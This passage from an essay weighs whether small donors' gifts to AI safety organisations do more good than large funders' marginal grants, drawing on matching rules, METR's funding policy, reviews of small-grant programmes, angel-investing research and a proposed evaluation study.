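The critic who replied to Todd pointed out that the 50% limit can have the effect of matching small donations one to one. If a funder always pays half, a small donor who gives $100 allows it to add another $100.

More generally, if the funder will provide at most a share *k* of the budget, each dollar from elsewhere lets it add *k*/(1 − *k*) dollars. This is $1 if the limit is 50%, but only 25 cents under GiveWell's 20% limit. The funder would otherwise have spent the matching money on its marginal grants, so a matching dollar adds only *r* − 1 to the total. Then

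*m* = *r* + [*k*/(1 − *k*)] × (*r* − 1).

With a 50% limit, *m* is 5 if *r* is 3, and 2 if *r* is 1.5. But if the group is only as good as the funder's marginal grants, *r* and *m* are both 1, and the match adds nothing. The match is worth more if the funder's money would otherwise have gone unspent for years.

All of this assumes that the 50% limit is what stops the funder from giving more. The table shows how a foundation might respond in three situations when small donors give a group another $10,000.

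| The foundation's position | Its response | What the group gains |
|---|---|---|
| At its 50% limit and wants to give more | Adds $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Already giving as much as it wants to | Does nothing | $10,000 |
| Filling the gap in a fixed budget | Gives $10,000 less | Nothing |

The critic thought the last of these was quite possible, because a charity that can use only a limited amount of money may raise it all whether or not a particular small donor gives. A flexible limit also weakens the match. If the foundation would go above 50% to keep a good group from shrinking, whatever the small gift allows would have happened anyway. A donor can ask the group whether its main funder has offered more on condition that others give too. If the group can't point to such an offer, she should assume there is no match.

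Even when a funder explicitly matches donations, the amount it gives can depend less on each gift than it seems to. In December 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched donations to MIRI. By MIRI's final count, about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the fund added its full match of $1.6 million. The donors gave about $200,000 more than the full match required, so losing any one gift smaller than that would not have reduced the match. Nobody could have known this on Christmas Eve, when donations stood at about $515,000 and a $5,000 gift could well have brought in another $5,000.

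### Whether small gifts make a group independent

If Coefficient gives Redwood Research the recommended $70 million over two years and limits itself to half of Redwood's budget, Redwood needs $35 million a year from other sources, or 7,000 gifts of $5,000 each year. At this scale, only other large funders can provide a real alternative to Coefficient. A $5,000 gift matters far more to a group with a budget of $100,000, since ten such gifts could cover half of it.

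Todd thought small donors helped diversify an organisation's funding until at least three large foundations supported it. The field has more large funders now than when he wrote in 2021, but their money doesn't always come from separate sources. Moskovitz, for example, supplied nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round this year. A group with grants from both that fund and Coefficient could still depend heavily on Moskovitz's money, even though different people decided on each grant.

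The opposite can happen with small donors, whose money comes from hundreds of bank accounts but may follow one decision. Todd warned that small donors diversify funding only if their choices are independent of the large funders'. Suppose a group gets $500,000 from a foundation and $5,000 from each of 100 small donors, 80 of whom chose it because the foundation did. If the foundation leaves and those 80 follow, the group loses $900,000 of its $1 million. If all 100 had judged the group for themselves and stayed, it would lose only $500,000.

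A donor can judge independently and still agree with the foundation, for example after reading the group's work and talking to people who use it. But a donor who tops up Coefficient's published grants to save time adds no second judgement, and the group would be wrong to present her gift as evidence of wider support. Deferring may still be sensible for her, but her gift doesn't have the extra benefit of independence.

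Small gifts give each donor very little influence. Someone who supplies 0.5% of a group's budget can't make it suppress a report by threatening to stop giving. Hundreds of small donors can still put pressure on a group if they all want the same thing. For example, an organisation that relies on public donations may learn that alarming reports raise more money than reassuring ones.

MIRI's fundraiser suggests that some small donors are loyal. About 155 of its 350 donors had given before, and they supplied 62% of the $1.8 million raised, although MIRI hadn't run a fundraiser since 2019. But Moskovitz then gave more than five times as much as all the donors together, and an anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million. These gifts and the fundraiser roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. A big gift with no conditions can leave a group freer than many small ones, because the donor can't easily take it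 back and the group doesn't have to please anyone to get next year's money.

### Money from AI companies

The source of a donation matters most when a recipient has to judge the donor's employer. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, assesses models from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. On its website, METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". Its *Featured Research* page says METR takes no payment for its risk assessments.

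METR used to be less strict. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual lab employees, with conditions such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping these gifts to less than half of its funding. Under the current rule, none of Anthropic's 5,300 employees can give to METR, however much their shares are worth, but a nurse with $2,000 to give can.

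This doesn't mean the nurse has an advantage over a large funder. A barrier raises *m* only if it stops the large funder from giving, and METR accepts plenty of institutional money. Its published supporters include the Audacious Project, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the UK's AI Security Institute and pooled funds run by Longview. If METR can make very good use of another $1 million, any of them could provide it. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's hiring to some degree, partly because AI companies were offering high pay. So *r* may be above 1, but the rule about employees isn't enough to show it.

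The rule could matter more as AI company employees begin to donate their shares. Groups that accept their money may soon have as much as they can use, while METR will have to rely on other donors. The nurse's gift would then do more good at METR than at those groups. Whether it would also do more good than a large funder's last dollar depends on how quickly funders without such a conflict of interest shift their money to METR.

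Refusing employees' money also doesn't remove every tie to AI companies. METR lists grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its support, and that fund's main backer, Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. METR also uses a significant number of free tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for using their models, from the companies it assesses. Small donors could help METR pay for tokens at the public price, but they can't buy it access to unreleased models.

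## What the record of small and independent grants shows

No published study appears to compare the results of small donors' gifts in AI safety with those of large funders' grants. The evidence comes from early donors' accounts of what they funded, a few follow-ups of small-grant programmes, and research on crowdfunding and angel investing, none of which measures *m* directly.

### The donors who came first

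A few independent donors funded work on AI risk before any large foundation made it a priority. In GiveWell's *Staff members’ personal donations for giving season 2016* (2016), Beckstead describes the EA Giving Group, the fund he ran with an anonymous private donor. From 2012 it supported organisations in effective altruism and others working on global catastrophic risks, especially those from AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the Future of Life Institute, 80,000 Hours and Founders Pledge got the most money. Most recipients were new or fairly young organisations.

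Open Philanthropy followed about four years later. In May 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the organization planned to make AI risk a major priority. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he called the field highly neglected and said that its individual donors seemed to have a different focus or to work on a smaller scale.

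The EA Giving Group backed the Future of Life Institute when it was young. Elon Musk then paid for most of the institute's AI safety grant programme, and Open Philanthropy added money in 2015. This looks like the sequence advocates of early giving hope for, but nobody knows whether Musk would have paid for the programme without the group's earlier support.

Shulman, who had advised the group, conceded that being early didn't prove its grants had done more good than the last dollar. But he thought it plausible that early donors do better across a whole portfolio of new causes, because they can take the easiest opportunities.

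Open Philanthropy's later grants also aren't independent evidence that the early ones were good, because it relied partly on advice from the same people. Beckstead worked at Open Philanthropy, which made its 2016 grants in these areas on his recommendation, and Shulman was a consultant to it.

Shulman thought much of the success he had seen among small donors came from having different values and beliefs rather than from being small. AI risk looked more important to donors who gave more weight to the distant future. Coefficient Giving now spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on AI risk, so a donor hoping to repeat this success would have to find something comparably important that large funders still doubt.

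The group's public list of grants gives no amounts, so we can't calculate a return on them. Beckstead thought the grants to its main recipients had gone well overall, but he had helped choose them.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's grantees

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) reviewed grants from two of the fund's rounds at least two years after the fund made them. He worked mostly alone, searching Google and two online forums for what each grantee had done, and deliberately kept the searches short.

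| Sempere's judgement | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. They received 41% of the money. Leaving out the six grants with very little information raises the success rate to 65%. Sempere excluded five other grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. If those five and the six with little information are all counted, the success rate is 39% if all eleven failed and 79% if they all succeeded. Sempere described the success rate as 30 to 40%.

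The grants with little information didn't necessarily fail. Sempere at first suspected that they had, but when he followed up on some of them, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find online.

The bigger problem is that Sempere compared grants with expectations, and a grant can meet expectations while doing much more or much less good than a large funder's last dollar. For example, the fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos had been getting about 20,000 views each, and the nine he made after the grant averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but he said its value depended on whether the videos led people to become researchers or donors or changed society in some other way, which he couldn't measure.

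Another grant, of $50,000, went to a community centre in Moscow. Its organiser told Sempere that the money had kept it open until 2020, after which it supported itself. Sempere judged the grant to be as successful as expected, but said it was hard for a non-Russian to evaluate.

He also found that applicants who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. This could help a small donor who has watched a friend do good research unpaid. But a foundation can also look at a track record, at least if the work is public.

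Small donors supplied some of the fund's money but didn't choose its grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) describes how, in one of the two rounds, the fund's managers voted independently and then discussed the applications until they agreed. They gave $875,150 to 21 recipients. An unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived during the round, enough to cover 82% of those grants. So although many small donors used this programme, its record is mainly evidence about experienced grantmakers who sometimes had large donors.

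### What lottery winners did

In *Donor Lottery Debrief*, Telleen-Lawton (2020) describes the two grants he made after winning the first donor lottery. In 2017 he gave $25,000 to the Czech Association for Effective Altruism, which had relied on volunteers and could now afford one full-time employee. After talking to one of its leaders, he believed that reaching this point without the grant would have taken at least eight more months. The association later helped organise a summer school on AI alignment and an AI safety research programme.

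By his own account, the grant mainly gave the association more time. A donor interested only in AI safety would also value only part of the association's work.

In 2020 he gave the remaining $23,500 to Epidemic Forecasting, a new group that used forecasts to help governments and others respond to COVID-19. He decided quickly because the group had to choose how many forecasters and engineers to hire, and institutional funders might have taken much longer. When he wrote his report a few months later, the group had produced some research and drug companies had shortlisted it to help with vaccine trials, but it was too early to say whether the grant had worked.

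Telleen-Lawton's experience supports the main argument for lotteries. With about $5,000 of his own to give, he would have spent a couple of hours choosing among organisations he knew. Winning made him look for projects that would act differently because of his money. But he took more than three years to give away all the winnings, and he thought he had lost at least $5,000 by not investing them more carefully in the meantime.

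He thought his biggest mistake was not telling more people that he had money to give. Neither recipient knew he was looking until he or a friend found them. He came to think there was more room for five- and six-figure gifts than he had expected, though perhaps only for donors well placed to hear about such opportunities. He gave much of the credit to living and working in the San Francisco Bay Area. A commenter living in Sweden doubted this was necessary, and knew of two projects that deserved funding.

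These are two grants, described by the person who made them. At least three lottery winners had published detailed reports by 2023, but some deal more with decisions than with results. Gleave (2018), in *2017 donor lottery report*, explained how he chose his recipients, said that several still needed a lot more money, and set out how he planned to judge his grants later.

One commenter worried that asking winners for public reports could make their grants worse by pushing them towards gifts that are easy to justify and away from new, small and risky projects. The commenter guessed that these projects could do 2 to 10 times as much good as the ones that traditional funders would also support, but gave no data.

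### ACX Grants and Manifund

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, ran two rounds of ACX Grants, in 2021 and 2024, at a total cost of about $3 million. AI safety was one of many fields he funded. After a year, the first-round grantees rated their own progress at 6.5 out of 10 on average, where 5 meant as good as expected. Alexander thought they might have set their expectations too low, exaggerated their progress, or really done better than expected.

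*ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (Alexander, 2025) collects grantees' accounts of their work, with Alexander's comments. Six of the first 24 projects on his list had sent no update that year. Some of his requests for updates had gone to spam folders, so a missing update doesn't show that a project failed.

One of the grants Alexander was proudest of began with someone he knew from his blog's comments, an experienced Australian lobbyist. He gave a small group in Australia an exploratory grant, which led, after some difficulties, to an organisation called Good Ancestors. Alexander credited it with getting the Australian government to sign an international declaration on AI safety, among other things. He thought its work alone repaid a substantial part of the whole programme's cost.

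But Alexander found, to his disappointment, that people with impressive credentials usually did better than small, scrappy startups. One of the best performers was Innovate Animal Ag, an animal welfare group that already had money from Open Philanthropy and whose founder had gone to Yale and worked at Google. When Alexander had liked an idea but doubted that it would lead to anything beyond an interesting first step, his doubts were almost always correct.

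This is some evidence against the claim that outsiders do best by funding people whose merit is hard to show, but it isn't conclusive, because someone with strong credentials is also more likely to find money elsewhere. Suppose a well-known group has a 60% chance of success but would have been funded anyway, and an unknown researcher has a 20% chance but no other funder. Funding the researcher may do more good, even though the group would look like the better choice in a list of past grants.

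Alexander also made a rough estimate of the programme's value. The startups it had helped were worth about $50 million, and a very early investor might own 5% of them, worth $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants were for would-be startups. If the rest did as well, they were worth another $10 million, for a total of about four times what the programme cost. He offered this only as a sanity check. Much of the startups' value came from one company, and the calculation assumes, rather than shows, that the charitable projects did as well as the startups. He leaned towards running another round, but didn't think the results made the decision obvious.

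Alexander did run another round. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants. He turned down some good ideas because he couldn't investigate them deeply enough to feel comfortable supporting them, which is also one of the limits that keep foundations from funding unfamiliar people.

Manifund's regranting programme doesn't seem to have a published review like Sempere's. In a separate experiment with Alexander, investors could buy stakes in charitable projects. Manifund's founder rated that experiment about 6 out of 10 and wanted more frequent evaluations of past work. Manifund's regrantors explain their grants in public, so an outsider could start a review without asking for access.

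A review of small grants would still need to compare them with large funders' grants. Coefficient Giving doesn't plan to publish detailed follow-ups on its grants. It once expected to follow up on individual grants in detail, but decided that this isn't very informative when it is deliberately taking risks in the hope of a few large successes, and it now does fairly light checks. So even if we knew that 65% of small donors' grants had succeeded, we wouldn't know whether a large funder's marginal grants did better.

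### Theatre audiences and angel investors

Outside AI safety, researchers have compared small backers with experts more directly. In *Wisdom or Madness?* (2016), Ethan Mollick and Ramana Nanda asked theatre experts to evaluate projects that had sought money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The experts and the crowd largely agreed. When they disagreed, the crowd had usually funded a project that the experts would not have. Projects chosen only by the crowd turned out about as well as those the experts also liked.

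This suggests that experts miss some good projects and that other people can find them. But a Kickstarter crowd combines many people's decisions, while a small donor often decides alone. Theatregoers are also judging something they might enjoy themselves, and they can see whether the play opens, whereas someone who funds AI safety research may never find out whether it reduced the risk of a catastrophe. The theatre experts also lacked the private information that AI safety grantmakers often have about applicants. The study could compare results only for projects the crowd had funded, so it couldn't show how many good ones the crowd had missed.

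Research on angel investors is closer to the argument for early gifts. In *Returns to Angel Investors in Groups* (2007), Robert Wiltbank and Warren Boeker surveyed 539 investors about 1,137 investments that had ended. On average, investors got back 2.6 times what they put in after three and a half years. But 52% of the investments lost money, and about three quarters of all the money returned came from the 7% that returned more than ten times the original sum.

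If gifts to AI safety follow the same pattern, a donor learns very little about her judgement from her own record. Someone who makes ten gifts, each with a 7% chance of great success, has a 48% chance of seeing no great successes. She could have excellent judgement and still see none, and a donor with poor judgement could see one by luck.

Wiltbank and Boeker also found that investments that received more than 20 hours of due diligence returned 5.9 times the original sum, compared with 1.1 times for the others. This fits the argument that careful research improves returns, but investors may simply have spent more time on companies that already looked good. Investors who had done badly may also have been less willing to answer the survey.

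A later study, *The Consequences of Entrepreneurial Finance* (2014), better addressed what would have happened without the money. William Kerr, Josh Lerner and Antoinette Schoar looked at two angel groups that were much more likely to fund a company once enough of their members were interested. They compared companies just above that level of interest with similar ones just below it. The companies above it were more likely to survive and grow, so the groups' support seemed to help. But the comparison didn't show that their support made companies more likely to raise money later.

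The last result gives donors reason to doubt that a small gift will attract a large grant. It may not fully apply to AI safety, since a promising company has many possible investors, while an AI safety project may have only a few possible funders. Donors also lack angel investors' financial incentive to choose well.

Most donors do far less than 20 hours of research. Hope Consulting's *Money for Good* (2010) surveyed about 4,000 Americans with household incomes above $80,000. While 85% said a nonprofit's performance was important to them, only 35% did any research before giving, and 3% gave based on how organisations compared. People who give to AI safety are probably more careful. But even Rebecca Raible, who worked for GiveWell, wrote in 2016 that she didn't plan to spend much time on her own donation because it was fairly small.

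### Gifts that nobody reports

A donor who paid a friend's rent in 2019 probably didn't announce it. The two of them may enjoy telling the story now if the friend runs a successful laboratory, but they have little reason to write about it if he gave up research after three months.

Publicizing successful gifts more often than others can greatly distort the record. Suppose 1,000 people each make one small gift and 50 of the gifts do very well. If the public hears about 40 of those 50 but only 19 of the other 950, then 68% of the gifts it hears about did very well, compared with 5% of all the gifts.

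The record can also omit successes. If a $2,000 gift kept someone in the field for the two months before a foundation hired her, she will thank the foundation in her later papers. Someone reviewing published grants will miss the donor's part in her career.

The donors whose results we know about were also unusual. Telleen-Lawton was on GiveWell's staff when he entered the lottery, and Gleave was an AI researcher. Beckstead advised a foundation on similar grants, and Alexander had a large readership to send him applications. Their successes suggest that independent grantmakers can find good projects, but are much weaker evidence of what an accountant with $3,000 and no contacts in the field can do.

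People also disagree about which outcomes are good. One of Alexander's grantees planned to build software for clinical trials, switched to AI safety after GPT-4 came out, and later worked on interpretability at Anthropic. This would please someone who thinks safety researchers do the most good inside AI companies, but someone who thinks Anthropic is making a dangerous race worse might prefer the clinical trial software. Since the grant was for that software, it's also unclear how much credit or blame the donor deserves for the grantee's later work.

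Lobbying is especially hard to judge. Some grantmakers told Alexander they had funded an organisation that looked excellent, but feared it had done more harm than good by drawing attention from more effective groups. The organisation would have looked successful in a review that counted meetings with politicians or bills introduced.

### A study that could settle it

A better study would begin before anyone knew how the gifts would turn out. Small donors would register every gift to AI safety, with the amount, their reasons and any other funders the recipient had approached, so that they couldn't leave out the failures later. Large funders would register the grants they had almost rejected, since those are closest to what their last dollar funds.

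Five years later, the researchers would match small gifts with large grants made in the same year for similar work by people with similar experience. Reviewers would read descriptions of the results without seeing who had funded them, and score how much good each project had done. The researchers would then divide each score by the project's cost, including the value of the time spent choosing grants. The reviewers should disagree about AI strategy, so that the study could show whether small donors do better only under some views of what helps.

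A second group would estimate what would have happened without each gift by asking recipients what they would have done and other funders what they would have paid for. The group could check these answers against what happened to applicants who narrowly missed funding, much as Kerr and his colleagues did.

The study would have to be large because great successes are rare. Suppose 7% of the large funders' marginal grants do extremely well, as in the angel investors' survey, and 14% of small donors' gifts do. The study would need about 300 grants on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 2% and 4%, it would need about 1,100. Enough marginal grants from large funders could be hard to find, since Coefficient published fewer than 250 AI safety grants in 2025, and many of those were probably well above its funding bar.

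Blinding would also be imperfect, because AI safety is a small field and many reviewers would recognise a project from its description. The researchers would have to decide how to divide the credit when a small donor and a foundation had both paid for the same work.

A foundation could run a cheaper version now by mixing 50 small donations from 2021, including unsuccessful ones, with 50 of the grants it was least sure about that year. Outside reviewers would then score all 100 without knowing who had funded each one. This would probably miss the rare great successes, but it could show whether small donors' typical choices were anywhere near as good as the foundation's marginal ones.

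Recipients might not welcome the attention. Sempere kept most of his individual judgements private because a bad review, especially a mistaken one, could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. He shared those judgements with some of the fund's managers and published only the totals and two examples, and a larger study could do the same.
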